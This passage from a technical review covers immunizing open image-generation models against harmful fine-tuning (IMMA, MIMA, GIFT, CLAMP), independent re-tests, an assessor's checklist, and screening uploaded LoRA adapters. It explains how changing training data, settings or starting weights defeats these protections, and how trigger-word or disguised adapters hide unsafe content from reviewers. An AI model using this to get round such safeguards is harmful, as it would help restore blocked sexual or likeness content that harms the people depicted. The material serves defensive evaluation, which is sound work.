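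Two of the ten DreamBooth results, for a chair and a lighthouse, were negative. Zheng and Yeh explain that DreamBooth failed to learn these objects even without IMMA, so there was nothing to prevent. Leaving them out raises DreamBooth's average DINO score to 17.7 percent, still the lowest of the three.

To check that people could still teach the model other objects, they introduced a relative SGR:

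$$\text{RSGR}=\frac{S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{other}}}\times100$$

$S_{\text{other}}$ is the similarity between the images that adapted models produce with and without IMMA when the object is permitted, and $S_{\text{target}}$ is that similarity when the object is forbidden. The RSGR was positive for every object and method, and Zheng and Yeh concluded that IMMA doesn't hurt the model's ability to learn other things.

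The measure can't support that conclusion, because a positive RSGR shows only that IMMA affected the forbidden object more than the others. If $S_{\text{other}}$ is 0.80 and $S_{\text{target}}$ is 0.50, the RSGR is 37.5 percent. It is also 37.5 percent if the values are 0.40 and 0.25, although the permitted object has then changed a great deal. Abdalla and colleagues tested IMMA and found that it severely reduced the quality of safe objects learned afterwards.

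Immunizing a model against LoRA with IMMA took only six minutes on one graphics processor. Sample images also suggest that a model immunized against DreamBooth resists Textual Inversion, and vice versa, though Zheng and Yeh give no numbers for this.

### MIMA: several concepts at once

IMMA was built for one concept, but a developer usually has several to block. Running IMMA on a car, then a castle, then a guitar protects against all three, but each run does more damage to the model's other concepts. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) proposed MIMA to immunize a model against a set of concepts together.

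For three forbidden objects, MIMA makes three copies of the model and trains each for one step on a different object. The outer step needs a single model, so MIMA merges the copies. For most weights, it takes the average. For the cross-attention matrices that produce keys and values, it solves

$$\min_{W}\;\lVert C_{\text{reg}}W-C_{\text{reg}}W_0\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad CW=O$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix and $W$ is the merged one. $C$ holds the encoded prompts for the forbidden objects, and $O$ holds the outputs the trained copies give for them. $C_{\text{reg}}$ holds encoded prompts for ordinary concepts. The merged matrix must therefore produce exactly the same output for "castle" as the castle copy does, and for "guitar" as the guitar copy does, while changing the outputs for ordinary concepts as little as possible.

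This problem has an exact solution, so the program can calculate how a small change to the released weights would affect the merged model. It uses that calculation to raise the loss on all the forbidden objects at once. The practice training uses the standard diffusion loss, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether an attacker will use LoRA or DreamBooth.

Zheng and Yeh erased groups of three objects with UCE, the formula-based erasure method, and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. A classifier recognized the erased objects in an average of 39.0 percent of images without immunization, compared with 1.42 percent with MIMA. Accuracy on other objects was 77.1 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for the erased model before immunization.

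That is a drop of 4.6 points, compared with 21.3 for IMMA. The two figures can't be compared directly because IMMA's tests started from ESD models. A fairer comparison is with two versions of IMMA that Zheng and Yeh extended to several concepts. The first trained on all the forbidden objects as a single dataset. It left accuracy on other objects at 83.9 percent but let accuracy on the forbidden ones return to 15.6 percent. The second merged only the key and value matrices and let accuracy on the forbidden objects return to 17.6 percent.

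MIMA's tests cover at most three concepts at once, and they don't show a clear trend as the number grows. The average DINO score rose from 27.5 percent for pairs of artistic styles to 40.6 percent for groups of three. For objects, it fell from 48.1 percent to 34.2 percent. The groups contained different concepts, which could account for either change. The accuracy figures cover only three groups of objects, and each experiment ran once with a fixed random seed, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with other seeds.

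One set of immunized weights partly resisted four methods of learning personal objects: Textual Inversion, DreamBooth, DreamBooth with LoRA, and Custom Diffusion, which trains the key and value matrices. The DINO score, averaged over these methods, was 20.7 percent for pairs of objects and 18.3 percent for groups of three.

### GIFT: disrupting the model's internal features

GIFT, from Abdalla and colleagues, addresses IMMA's lack of protection for safe content and the possibility that a model still represents a concept internally when it can no longer generate images of it.

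Each layer of the denoising network passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Suppose the middle layers still respond to parachutes in the usual way but the last few layers scramble the picture. The model would seem unable to draw a parachute, though someone could restore the ability by repairing only the last layers. Abdalla and colleagues express this through an inequality from information theory:

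$$\text{MI}(x;a)\;\ge\;\text{MI}(x;y)$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much one variable reveals about another. Here $x$ is a forbidden picture with its prompt, $a$ is the network's activations, and $y$ is its output. The output can't contain more information about $x$ than the activations do, so removing that information from $a$ also limits how much $y$ can contain. Removing it only from $y$ may leave much of it in $a$.

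GIFT therefore adds a second part to the immunization loss:

$$L_{\text{immunize}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{j}\text{MSE}(a_j,n_j)$$

The first part has a minus sign, so lowering $L_{\text{immunize}}$ makes the model worse at predicting the noise in forbidden pictures. The second part pushes the activations of each layer, $a_j$, towards random noise, $n_j$. MSE is the average squared difference between them, and $\beta$ sets how much this part counts. The noise has the same mean and variance as the original activations, which keeps the activations within their usual range and helps the rest of the network keep working.

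The program alternates this with ordinary training on 500 safe pictures. It trains the whole denoising network on the safe pictures but uses the immunization loss to change only the cross-attention layers. Unlike IMMA, GIFT never simulates an attacker. Its two nested problems are preserving safe content and disrupting forbidden content.

Abdalla and colleagues argue that alternating the steps works better than adding the two losses together. With step sizes $\alpha_P$ for preservation and $\alpha_I$ for immunization, two consecutive steps change the cross-attention weights $\psi$ to approximately

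$$\psi-\alpha_P\nabla L_P-\alpha_I\nabla L_I+\alpha_P\alpha_I\,\nabla^2L_I\,\nabla L_P$$

$L_P$ is the loss on safe pictures and $L_I$ is the immunization loss. Simply adding the losses would not produce the last term. According to Abdalla and colleagues, this term keeps the immunization steps from interfering with preservation. However, it is multiplied by the product of two small step sizes, which is 0.0001 if both are 0.01. So the safe pictures themselves may account for most of the improvement over IMMA, which uses none.

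Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects and ten artistic styles. Judged by CLIP score, GIFT resisted fine-tuning on forbidden objects about as well as IMMA. Models protected with GIFT made pictures of safe objects that scored close to the unprotected model's, while those from models protected with IMMA scored much lower.

The protection weakened with longer training. A model immunized against Van Gogh's style produced only noise for roughly the first 600 steps of fine-tuning. It then began to reproduce paintings from the training set, but it couldn't apply the style to a cat when prompted. Abdalla and colleagues see this as a good balance, because a model that can't memorize anything would be of little use for harmless fine-tuning. That view is reasonable for an artist worried about imitation, but less reassuring for sexual content, where even a rough copy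 of a training picture could cause harm.

Immunizing a model with GIFT didn't require knowing which adaptation method would be used later. In sample images, a LoRA restored erased content to an ESD model but not to one immunized with GIFT. But Abdalla and colleagues immunized against only one concept at a time, and they warn that the method needs a representative set of forbidden pictures. They also expect more damage where safe and unsafe pictures look alike, which is a problem for a company that wants to block sexual images but still let users generate pictures of people at the beach.

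### Slowing down learning

None of these methods explains when immunization should be possible. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for a much simpler case, in which someone keeps a network's features fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top.

Their answer depends on the shape of the loss, which we can picture as a landscape where height represents error and training moves downhill. In a round bowl, training reaches the bottom quickly. In a long, narrow valley, a large step would hit the steep sides, so training has to take small steps and moves slowly along the nearly flat floor.

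The condition number, $\kappa$, measures how stretched the valley is. It is the largest curvature divided by the smallest:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

A value of 1 describes a round bowl. For a suitable loss and a fixed step size, the distance to the best solution $w^*$ after $t$ steps satisfies

$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2$$

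If $\kappa$ is 10, this guarantees that the squared distance falls to 1 percent of its starting value within 44 steps. If $\kappa$ is 1,000, it guarantees the same reduction within about 4,600 steps. The formula gives only an upper limit, so training can go faster.

Under this definition, an immunized model has a much higher condition number for the harmful task than the raw data would give. The condition number for the permitted task must be no higher than before, and the model must still perform that task well.

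Whether this is possible depends on the data. Suppose each picture has two features. The harmful data has curvatures of 4 and 1 along them, and the permitted data has 1 and 4, so both tasks start with $\kappa=4$. If the developer doubles the first feature, its curvature quadruples. The harmful task then has curvatures of 16 and 1, so its $\kappa$ rises to 16 and it becomes harder to learn. The permitted task has curvatures of 4 and 4, so its $\kappa$ falls to 1 and it becomes easier to learn.

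If both datasets had curvatures of 4 and 1, the same change would raise $\kappa$ to 16 for both. Zheng and colleagues show more generally that the strength of immunization depends on the angles between the main directions of the two datasets. If they line up completely, no set of features can slow one task and speed up the other. This supports the warning about similar-looking pictures that came with GIFT, although the proof doesn't cover image generators.

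Their training method adds one term that raises the harmful task's condition number and another that lowers the permitted task's. They tested it on linear models and on two kinds of deep image classifier, ResNet and ViT. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a ResNet in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* and found that the protection varied widely. Immunization reduced the average accuracy of a newly trained flower classifier only slightly, from 75.2 to 71.2 percent. Average accuracy at recognizing car models in web photographs fell by about a third, from 11.7 to 7.8 percent.

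In the linear case, stretching the features slows learning but doesn't remove any information, as long as the stretch can be reversed. With enough training, the harmful classifier can still become as good as it would have been without immunization. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a follow-up on language models, refines the account of when harmful fine-tuning is slow. It also proposes creating plateaus, which are flat regions of the loss that give training little direction.

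CLAMP, which Sarker and colleagues presented in 2026, is meant to resist fine-tuning that continues for thousands of steps. Li and colleagues describe it as making harmful fine-tuning "contractive". A contractive process in mathematics brings different starting points closer together at each step. For example, if each step halves the distance to some fixed point, a point that starts 8 units away is 1 unit away after three steps. If the fixed point is a model that draws the forbidden concept badly, further training won't teach the model to draw it well. A real network will follow this principle only approximately.

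CLAMP works on image generators, classifiers and language models. When Li and colleagues tested it on five artistic styles, with fine-tuning that followed the method's original setup, its SGR ranged from 18.4 to 40.1 percent. The average was 29.5 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for IMMA, using the mean of the CLIP, DINO and LPIPS scores. They also found that these protections weaken substantially when the fine-tuning differs from what the developer expected (see the next section).

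### Making erasure last

A developer can immunize a model after erasing a concept from it, to keep the concept from returning. The object tests of IMMA and MIMA both did this, and recognition of the erased objects after LoRA training stayed near its level just after erasure.

Combining ESD and IMMA doesn't always work, so developers shouldn't assume it will protect better than either one alone. When Abdalla and colleagues applied both to explicit content, the model failed to block that content and also learned safe concepts poorly. IMMA alone blocked the content but also impaired safe concepts. The combined result conflicts with Zheng and Yeh's results for objects and with the modest benefit they reported for nudity. The kind of content, the fine-tuning method and the length of training all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the failure.

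After applying GIFT, Abdalla and colleagues gave the model 1,000 steps of ordinary training on a harmless prompt, a photograph of a barn and mountains. The model then drew safe content better and became more resistant to explicit fine-tuning. This is surprising because Kim and colleagues and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that harmless training can revive erased content. Perhaps GIFT's noise leaves less knowledge for such training to revive, but Abdalla and colleagues leave the explanation to later work. A company that wants to use this extra step should test it on its own model first.

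### Protecting pictures instead of models

Tools such as Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth change pictures rather than models. Before publishing a picture, its owner can use these tools to add slight disturbances, meant to be invisible, that interfere with later fine-tuning on it. Glaze and Mist are for artists who want to prevent imitation of their style, while Anti-DreamBooth targets DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that can learn a particular person's face.

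These tools require the people at risk to protect themselves. An artist has to process each picture before posting it, and a private person would have to do the same with holiday photographs, including those taken by friends. Zheng and Yeh consider this the main weakness of the approach and argue that the companies releasing the models should be responsible for protection instead.

Zheng and Yeh also compared IMMA with Mist. Both stopped Textual Inversion from learning an object from sample images, but Mist failed for some objects and against DreamBooth. In a study with 30 people, most preferred the results of fine-tuning on unprotected pictures to those from Mist-protected pictures for seven of ten objects. All 30 preferred the results from the unprotected model to those from the model protected with IMMA. Zheng and Yeh designed IMMA, so an independent test would carry more weight. *A Low-Rank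 Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models* (Zhu and Huang, 2026) shows that model developers can also make fine-tuning work on protected pictures.

Still, the tools can cover cases that immunization can't. An artist doesn't need a developer's cooperation to use Glaze, and the protection stays with the picture. Immunization protects only the model that received it, and people can switch to another. It also requires the developer to know the forbidden concept in advance. Zheng and Yeh show that IMMA can stop a model from learning a particular person's face, but the method needs pictures of that person, so no company could do this for everyone.

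Perturbing pictures to prevent fine-tuning on them does not protect photographs that are already online. It is also no use against broad categories such as sexual content, which only the model's developer can address, because the people who make or collect such pictures for fine-tuning have no reason to protect them.

### Choosing a method

A developer should immunize a model against a kind of content rather than against particular people, because there are too many people to cover. Medeiros and colleagues found LoRAs of 141 female celebrities through the guides on a single forum, while MIMA's tests cover at most three concepts. For the company in our example, the content to immunize against is photorealistic sexual content, which is a single but very varied category. The company could instead give MIMA two or three narrower categories, though nobody has shown that these would cover all of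 it.

| Method | Concepts immunized together | Developer must choose an adaptation method to simulate | Reported damage to other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | One; three in a preliminary test | Yes | Accuracy on other objects fell from 70.6 to 49.3 percent |
| MIMA | Two or three | No | Accuracy on other objects fell from 81.7 to 77.1 percent |
| GIFT | One | No | Safe objects scored close to those of the unprotected model |

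For a single concept, GIFT is a better first choice than IMMA because it does less harm to safe content. For two or three concepts, MIMA has the best evidence. CLAMP seems worth trying where long fine-tuning is the main concern. The condition-number method is more useful for understanding the problem, since its tests cover classifiers, not image generators.

Compute hardly affects the choice. IMMA took six minutes, and MIMA's reported time per step implies a total of roughly 13 to 22 minutes for three concepts. GIFT also ran on one graphics processor. These models were small by today's standards, so immunizing a 32-billion-parameter model would take much more compute, but probably still very little compared with its original training.

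Damage to benign use matters more. MIMA's settings were a compromise between blocking forbidden concepts and preserving others, and GIFT's $\beta$ can also shift this balance. The company could decide how much damage it will accept, then look for the strongest protection within that limit. Its goal is for LoRAs for ordinary subjects and styles to keep working, so checking overall image quality isn't enough. It has to train such LoRAs on both the original and the immunized model and compare the results, especially for subjects that resemble the forbidden content, such as swimmers and classical nudes. Most of the expense will come from training and judging these test adapters.

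## Testing whether immunization holds

A developer who immunizes a model has to show that it still draws ordinary pictures well (primary utility), that the forbidden concept stays hard to learn (harmful inadaptability), and that people can still fine-tune the model for permitted purposes (benign adaptability). These terms come from Li and colleagues at Virginia Tech. The difficulty is meeting all three requirements at once. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers would make the forbidden concept very hard to learn, while leaving the model unchanged would satisfy the other two requirements.

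### How hard is hard enough

Before anyone can test whether a concept is "hard to learn", they need a definition. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, proposed one for language models that also suits image models. The developer chooses a score for harmful output and a limit, $\tau$, that the score must not exceed. Write $f(t)$ for the score after someone has fine-tuned the model for $t$ steps. Then

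$$\text{strong resistance: } f(t)\le\tau \text{ for every } t,\qquad \text{weak resistance: } f(t)\le\tau \text{ for every } t\le T$$

A model with strong resistance stays under the limit however long training lasts. A model with weak resistance stays under it for $T$ steps, and the developer tries to make $T$ larger than the number of steps an attacker can run. Experiments alone can only demonstrate weak resistance, because every experiment ends after a finite number of steps. GIFT, for example, blocked Van Gogh's style for about 600 steps.

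The limit set on harmfulness matters as much as the number of steps. A strict developer would set it at the safe model's score before any fine-tuning, while a lenient one would only require the immunized model to be less harmful than an unprotected model after the same fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues accept the lenient limit as an early research goal but don't consider it a real defence.

By that standard, the similarity gap ratio (SGR) is a lenient measure. A positive SGR means that immunization made the adapted model's pictures less like the forbidden concept, but they may still be similar enough to do harm. IMMA came much nearer to the strict limit with erased objects, which appeared almost as rarely after LoRA training as before it.

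Rosati and colleagues also require protection to generalize, because the developer won't have the attacker's data. They suggest leaving one subcategory out of immunization and testing on it. For example, a developer using hats as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content could immunize a model against nine kinds of hat and then try to teach it a tenth. They treat benign fine-tuning as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected, but they warn that such a model would give people with harmless aims a reason to undo the defence. For an open image model, benign fine-tuning is close to essential because users expect to make LoRAs.

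### Why repeating the simulated attack overstates protection

IMMA's object results came from a test that closely resembled the simulation used to immunize the models. Zheng and Yeh immunized the models against LoRA and then tested them with LoRA. The test pictures were new, but they came from the same image model as the pictures used for immunization.

The two-number model from the last section shows what such a test can miss. Suppose an adapter can now learn the concept by two routes, so that the output is $\theta_1\phi_1+\theta_2\phi_2$. The adapter's numbers, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, start at zero, and the released weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, are both 2. As before, the target is 1 and the step size is 0.1. An adapter that trains only $\phi_1$ reaches an output of 0.8 after one step. The developer simulates this adapter and lowers $\theta_1$ to 0.5, after which the same adapter reaches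 only 0.05. If we treat the output as a similarity score, the SGR is

$$\frac{0.80-0.05}{0.80}\times100\approx94\text{ percent}$$

An adapter that trains only $\phi_2$ still reaches 0.8, as it did before immunization, so its SGR is zero. Both measurements are correct, but a developer who repeats only the simulated attack will report 94 percent.

Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the simulated attacker. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Here the examples are attacks. Optimizing against only one kind of attack does not select for weights that resist other kinds, though it may produce them by luck.

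Developers have tried some variations, such as Zheng and Yeh's cross-test of DreamBooth and Textual Inversion. In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on the attacker's progress under CLAMP, and this limit extends beyond the training steps they simulated. But they describe the training as "locally contractive", which may not hold for weights far from the ones they examined.

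*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) predates all of these methods but offers a better way to test a defence. The researchers trained a small language model to recognize professions from short biographies while making it hard to adapt to recognizing gender. They let a simulated attacker search for the best fine-tuning set-up in 50 trials, then repeated the search six times with different random seeds and data. The attacker could even choose the set-up using the data on which it would be scored. The model still did about as badly at recognizing gender as one with random weights. This was a small experiment on one pair of tasks, but a defence that survives such a search has passed a much harder test than one that faces a single fixed attacker.

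### The Virginia Tech re-test

Li and colleagues re-tested four immunization methods using code or models from the methods' developers. They tested IMMA and CLAMP on the styles of five artists in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MIMA on four groups of two or three artists. For image classifiers, they tested the condition-number method and CLAMP on four tasks. They first repeated the fine-tuning from each method's original study, then varied the training data, fine-tuning settings and starting weights. Each time, they compared the immunized model with an unprotected one.

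| Method | Tested on | SGR with the original fine-tuning (%) | SGR after a change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMA | Mean of four groups of artists | 20.77 | 8.20 under one change, -5.30 under another |
| IMMA | One artist | 23.57 | -1.53 |
| CLAMP | The same artist | 37.18 | 31.92 |
| IMMA | Mean of five artists | 20.0 | 6.2 |
| CLAMP | Mean of five artists | 29.5 | 15.5 |

The last four rows use the same combination of changes. CLAMP kept most of its protection for the artist in the third row but lost more than half for each of the other four. A different change also lowered that artist's score to 16.91, so a single good result is weak evidence that CLAMP's protection withstands such changes.

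A negative SGR means the immunized model learned the forbidden style better than the unprotected one. For MIMA, the researchers had already erased the styles from the unprotected model, so a value of -5.30 suggests that immunization added nothing to erasure and may have made relearning slightly easier. IMMA's -1.53 is better read as no protection, because its standard deviation across random seeds was 1.57.

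SGR could also fall because a change made the unprotected model learn less well. Li and colleagues checked for this by reporting the similarity scores themselves. In one comparison on Van Gogh's style, using DINO features, the unprotected model scored 0.488 before the change and 0.485 after it, while the score of the model immunized with IMMA rose from 0.352 to 0.421. SGR fell from 27.9 to 13.2 percent almost entirely because the immunized model had learned the style better. For that kind of change, the immunized model's score rose in 28 of 30 comparisons.

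The classifiers gave similar results. SGR for recognizing car models fell from 20.99 to -2.25 percent with the condition-number method and from 38.05 to 16.95 percent with CLAMP. In some cases there was little protection to lose, such as the 4.65 percent for the condition-number method on a set of food pictures.

Li and colleagues also found that the condition-number method worked less well when they immunized with synthetic pictures and then fine-tuned on real ones. For car models, SGR was 6.71 percent, compared with 20.99 percent when they immunized with real pictures. For flowers, it was -4.98 percent instead of 5.61 percent. A developer who can't lawfully hold the forbidden material and has to use a benign proxy would face the same problem, and probably a worse one, since the proxy differs from the real content far more than a synthetic car differs from a photograph of one.

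#### When the developer expects the change

A developer could include more kinds of attack in the simulation. Li and colleagues tried this with IMMA, immunizing the model against several variations of one change to the fine-tuning and then testing it with a variation they had left out. The average SGR for the five artists was 18.8 percent with the original fine-tuning and 8.8 percent with the changed fine-tuning. Without the extra preparation, the changed fine-tuning had produced an average of 9.1 percent, so the preparation made practically no difference.

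In another experiment, the simulation included the exact change the attacker would make. After that change, IMMA's average was 6.0 percent, compared with 6.8 percent without this preparation, and CLAMP's was 14.7 percent, compared with 20.6 percent.

These results complicate the overfitting explanation. If the only problem were a mismatch between the simulated and real attackers, removing it should have restored the protection. Some changes may make fine-tuning more effective against these defences even if the developer expects them. A broader simulation may therefore not be enough, and the immunization methods may need to change.

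### How much weight the re-test can bear

The study is strong evidence against claims that these methods reliably protect art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The changes lowered SGR for every artist and group in the main experiments, though some drops were smaller than the variation between runs. Chris Thomas is an author of both CLAMP and the re-test, so the criticism of CLAMP comes partly from its own team. He may also have had an interest in CLAMP doing better than its rivals, which it did on average.

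The results are harder to interpret for a company releasing a model today. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and most of the LoRAs that Africa and colleagues surveyed were for the newer FLUX family. A larger model might be harder to immunize because it offers more ways to learn a concept, or easier because the developer can change more weights without harming other content. The re-test can't settle this, but its additional experiments with CLAMP on three language models suggest that the problem extends beyond one old image model. When the researchers changed the training data, the protected models' share of harmful answers after fine-tuning rose from less than 5 percent to at least 59 percent. The unprotected models also became more harmful, but CLAMP's advantage over them largely disappeared.

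Styles are also a limited proxy for sexual content, because a style affects the whole picture and people can disagree about whether an imitation succeeds. The results for styles give no reason to expect better protection against nudity, but they can't show how often that protection would fail.

It is also unclear what the scores mean in practice. Li and colleagues show sample pictures in which the styles return, but they did not ask people to judge whether the imitations could pass for an artist's work. A small SGR can go with almost complete protection, as in IMMA's result for French horns. A fall from 20 to 8 percent could be a large or small loss of protection in practice. A value near or below zero is clearer, because the protected model then has no measured advantage over the unprotected one.

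Li and colleagues tested only one of their three requirements, resistance to harmful fine-tuning. They give no results for ordinary images from the immunized models or for benign LoRAs. They also report standard deviations without stating how many seeds they used.

GIFT was not among the four methods, but the re-test shows why a developer can't rely on the results from Abdalla and colleagues alone. GIFT could be less prone to this kind of overfitting because it doesn't simulate an attacker, but it could still depend too closely on the forbidden pictures it trains on. A developer would need an independent test to find out.

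Other researchers have recognized parts of the problem. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* warns that protection based on the condition number may not persist, and proposes a measure of how much of it remains. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* assumes that attackers control the fine-tuning settings within a training budget. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) describes an image-model defence intended to hold across datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings. These aims are right, but the evidence for the new methods comes from their own developers, as it did for IMMA and CLAMP.

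### Whether partial protection is worth having

A defence that eventually fails can still stop people who give up before it does. Henderson and colleagues set out this argument for language models and proposed two ways to measure the added cost. A defence can increase the number of examples that an attacker needs, or the amount of computing. For computing, they compare the cost of reaching a given performance $p$ from random weights with the cost of reaching it from the released model:

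$$\text{saving}=C_{\text{random}}(p)-C_{\text{released}}(p)$$

Ideally, an attacker would save no compute on a harmful task by starting from the released model. Image models are far from this ideal before immunization, since adapting one can take less than one GPU-hour, while training an early Stable Diffusion model from scratch took well over 100,000. Even if immunization made an adaptation take 1,000 GPU-hours, the attacker would save more than 99 percent of the GPU-hours needed to train from scratch.

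The ideal may be stricter than necessary. A thousand GPU-hours is about six weeks on one graphics processor, which would deter many people making a LoRA at home. A tenfold increase, from one hour to ten, would only mean leaving the computer on overnight. Requiring more training pictures would do little to prevent sexual images of adults, since such pictures are easy to collect, but it might protect a painter who has published only a few works.

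Sharing weakens the argument. The "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted averaged about 430 downloads each. If a maker spent 1,000 GPU-hours on one adapter and 430 people used it, that would be little more than two GPU-hours per user. The maker still has to do all the training, so immunization might reduce the number of adapters made, but it wouldn't deter people from downloading one that already works. Attackers can also switch to an open model without immunization, so immunization can't add much more work than switching would.

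The SGR figures don't measure time, money or skill. Li and colleagues describe the changes they tested as low-cost, which suggests these defences would hardly slow down someone who knew what to change. A beginner might still fail and give up, at least until someone wrote a guide.

Researchers could test how well immunization deters people by using a harmless subject, such as a cartoon fox, in place of unsafe content. They would ask people with different levels of experience to teach the fox to an immunized model and an ordinary one, give some of them a guide, and record their working hours, computing costs, failed attempts and final results. After an immunized model is released, researchers could also compare how often people upload working adapters for it and for similar unprotected models, and what makers charge for them. If immunization made beginners fail much more often even with a guide,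 that would be good evidence that it is a useful deterrent.

For now, the argument that immunization forces attackers to use more resources supports adding it as an extra layer but doesn't justify removing other safeguards. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of language models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They acknowledge that durable safeguards could make attacks require more resources, but warn against relying too heavily on the current ones.

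### A checklist for assessors

Someone assessing a claim of immunization should expect the developer to report the following:

- Scores for the unprotected and immunized models before and after the same fine-tuning, with the underlying figures as well as the SGR. The unprotected model must be able to learn the test concept, or there is nothing to prevent. If the developer also used erasure, the results should separate its effect from that of immunization.
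- The attack that the developer simulated and everything the tests kept the same. The tests should then vary the training data, fine-tuning settings and starting weights, first separately and then together. At least one tester should know how the defence works and try to defeat it.
- Results on forbidden content that the developer did not use for immunization, including whole subcategories.
- The length of the longest fine-tuning run, and whether the forbidden concept was still becoming clearer when it stopped.
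- The number of repeated runs and the spread of their results. The developer should repeat the immunization as well as the fine-tuning, since one set of immunized weights may be unusually good.
- The worst result for each concept alongside the mean. CLAMP's average of 15.5 percent in the re-test included one artist at 31.92 and another at 6.40.
- The number of adapters that succeeded, using a definition of success that the developer fixed beforehand and people checked by eye. For our example company, 300 runs of one set-up without a success can't rule out failure under another.
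- The quality of the immunized model's ordinary pictures, and the time that benign LoRAs take to train and how well they work. These tests should include permitted subjects close to the forbidden content, where damage is most likely.

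## Screening an adapter after it has been made

No immunization method has yet proved reliable, so people will keep making adapters that restore unsafe content, and some will upload them. A hosting site can still reject these adapters before other people download them. To screen an adapter, the site can read the uploader's description, generate sample images with the adapter, or examine its weights.

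### What the uploader's records show

Most hosts start with the description, tags, trigger words and sample images that come with an upload, because these take almost no effort to check and many people label their files openly. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 221,304 files on Civitai, of which 33,804, or 15 percent, were flagged as depicting real people. A search of names and tags would find many such files, but it would miss a file whose uploader left the description blank or made it up.

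Adapter files often contain a second set of records, which the training software writes automatically. In their survey of 63,288 LoRAs, Africa and colleagues found that the contents of these records depended mostly on which program the maker had used. About 21 percent of the LoRAs came from a program that stores the training settings, information about the pictures, and how often each caption and trigger word appeared. Another 45 percent came from a program that stores only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The records in the remaining LoRAs varied. A reviewer could therefore learn much more from one LoRA's records than from another's, even if both LoRAs were of the same cartoon fox.

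The researchers searched the 13,224 detailed records for signs that a maker might have hidden something behind a trigger. A rare trigger word appeared in 12.4 percent of them, 1.6 percent showed use of DreamBooth's prior preservation or a similar technique, and only 22 adapters had both.

This is weak evidence that hidden content is rare, because four-fifths of the LoRAs had no detailed record to search and uploaders control what the records contain. The signs are also poor evidence of bad intent, because a rare word plus prior preservation is the standard DreamBooth recipe. A host can use records to find files that deserve a closer look, but the absence of these signs doesn't show that a file is safe.

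### What sample images miss

A host could ignore the records and test the adapter by generating pictures with it, but an adapter with a trigger word can pass this test unless the reviewer types that word.

Suppose the trigger for the cartoon fox is a made-up five-letter word. There are $26^5$, or about 11.9 million, possibilities. At one picture a second, trying them all would take more than four months, and the reviewer wouldn't know that the word had five letters. Africa and colleagues also warn of disguised adapters, which look benign in ordinary use and whose descriptions and triggers may not reveal what they can do. MasqLoRA (2026) is an example.

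In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how often sampling fails. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA to draw particular celebrities or cartoon characters, then tried to detect what each model had learned. The simplest method turned reference pictures into captions, used the captions as prompts, and ran an image classifier on the generated images. It found only 6 percent of the celebrities the models had learned, with no false alarms, and 66 percent of the cartoon characters.

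Programs that search for an effective prompt found more of the celebrities, between 76 and 98 percent. But they also flagged many models that hadn't learned the celebrity, so their overall accuracy was only 51 to 75 percent, where guessing would give about 50. Checking one model for one person took 16 to 34 minutes. Part of the problem is that the classifiers are usually trained on photographs and can misjudge generated pictures.

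Hosts receive too many adapters to test each one by generating images. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs were trained through Civitai in a single month. It also points out that reviewers can't generate images to check for child sexual abuse material, even when they suspect an adapter can produce it. In the United States and several other jurisdictions, attempting to generate such images is unlawful, whatever the purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds.

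### Reading the weights

Weight-space screening uses an adapter's parameters to judge what it was trained on, without generating images. Africa and colleagues look for the output direction $w$ of the rank-one update described earlier. This direction stays in the file even if the cue $a$ is a secret word.

A real LoRA mixes several pairs of cues and directions in each layer. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, separates them:

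$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0$$

Each unit vector $v$ is a cue direction, each unit vector $u$ is an output direction, and each $\sigma$ is the strength of its pair. The method keeps only $u_1$, the leading left singular vector, which is the direction in which the adapter changes the layer's output most strongly.

Take a layer with two numbers, as before, and the correction

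$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&6\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=6\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The stronger pair has strength 6 and output direction $(1,0)$, so $u_1=(1,0)$. If the maker halves the whole correction, the strengths fall to 3 and 0.5, but $u_1$ stays the same. The vector records what the adapter adds and ignores how much. (The signs are arbitrary, since $-u_1$ with $-v_1$ gives the same product, so the program first brings the signs into line across adapters.)

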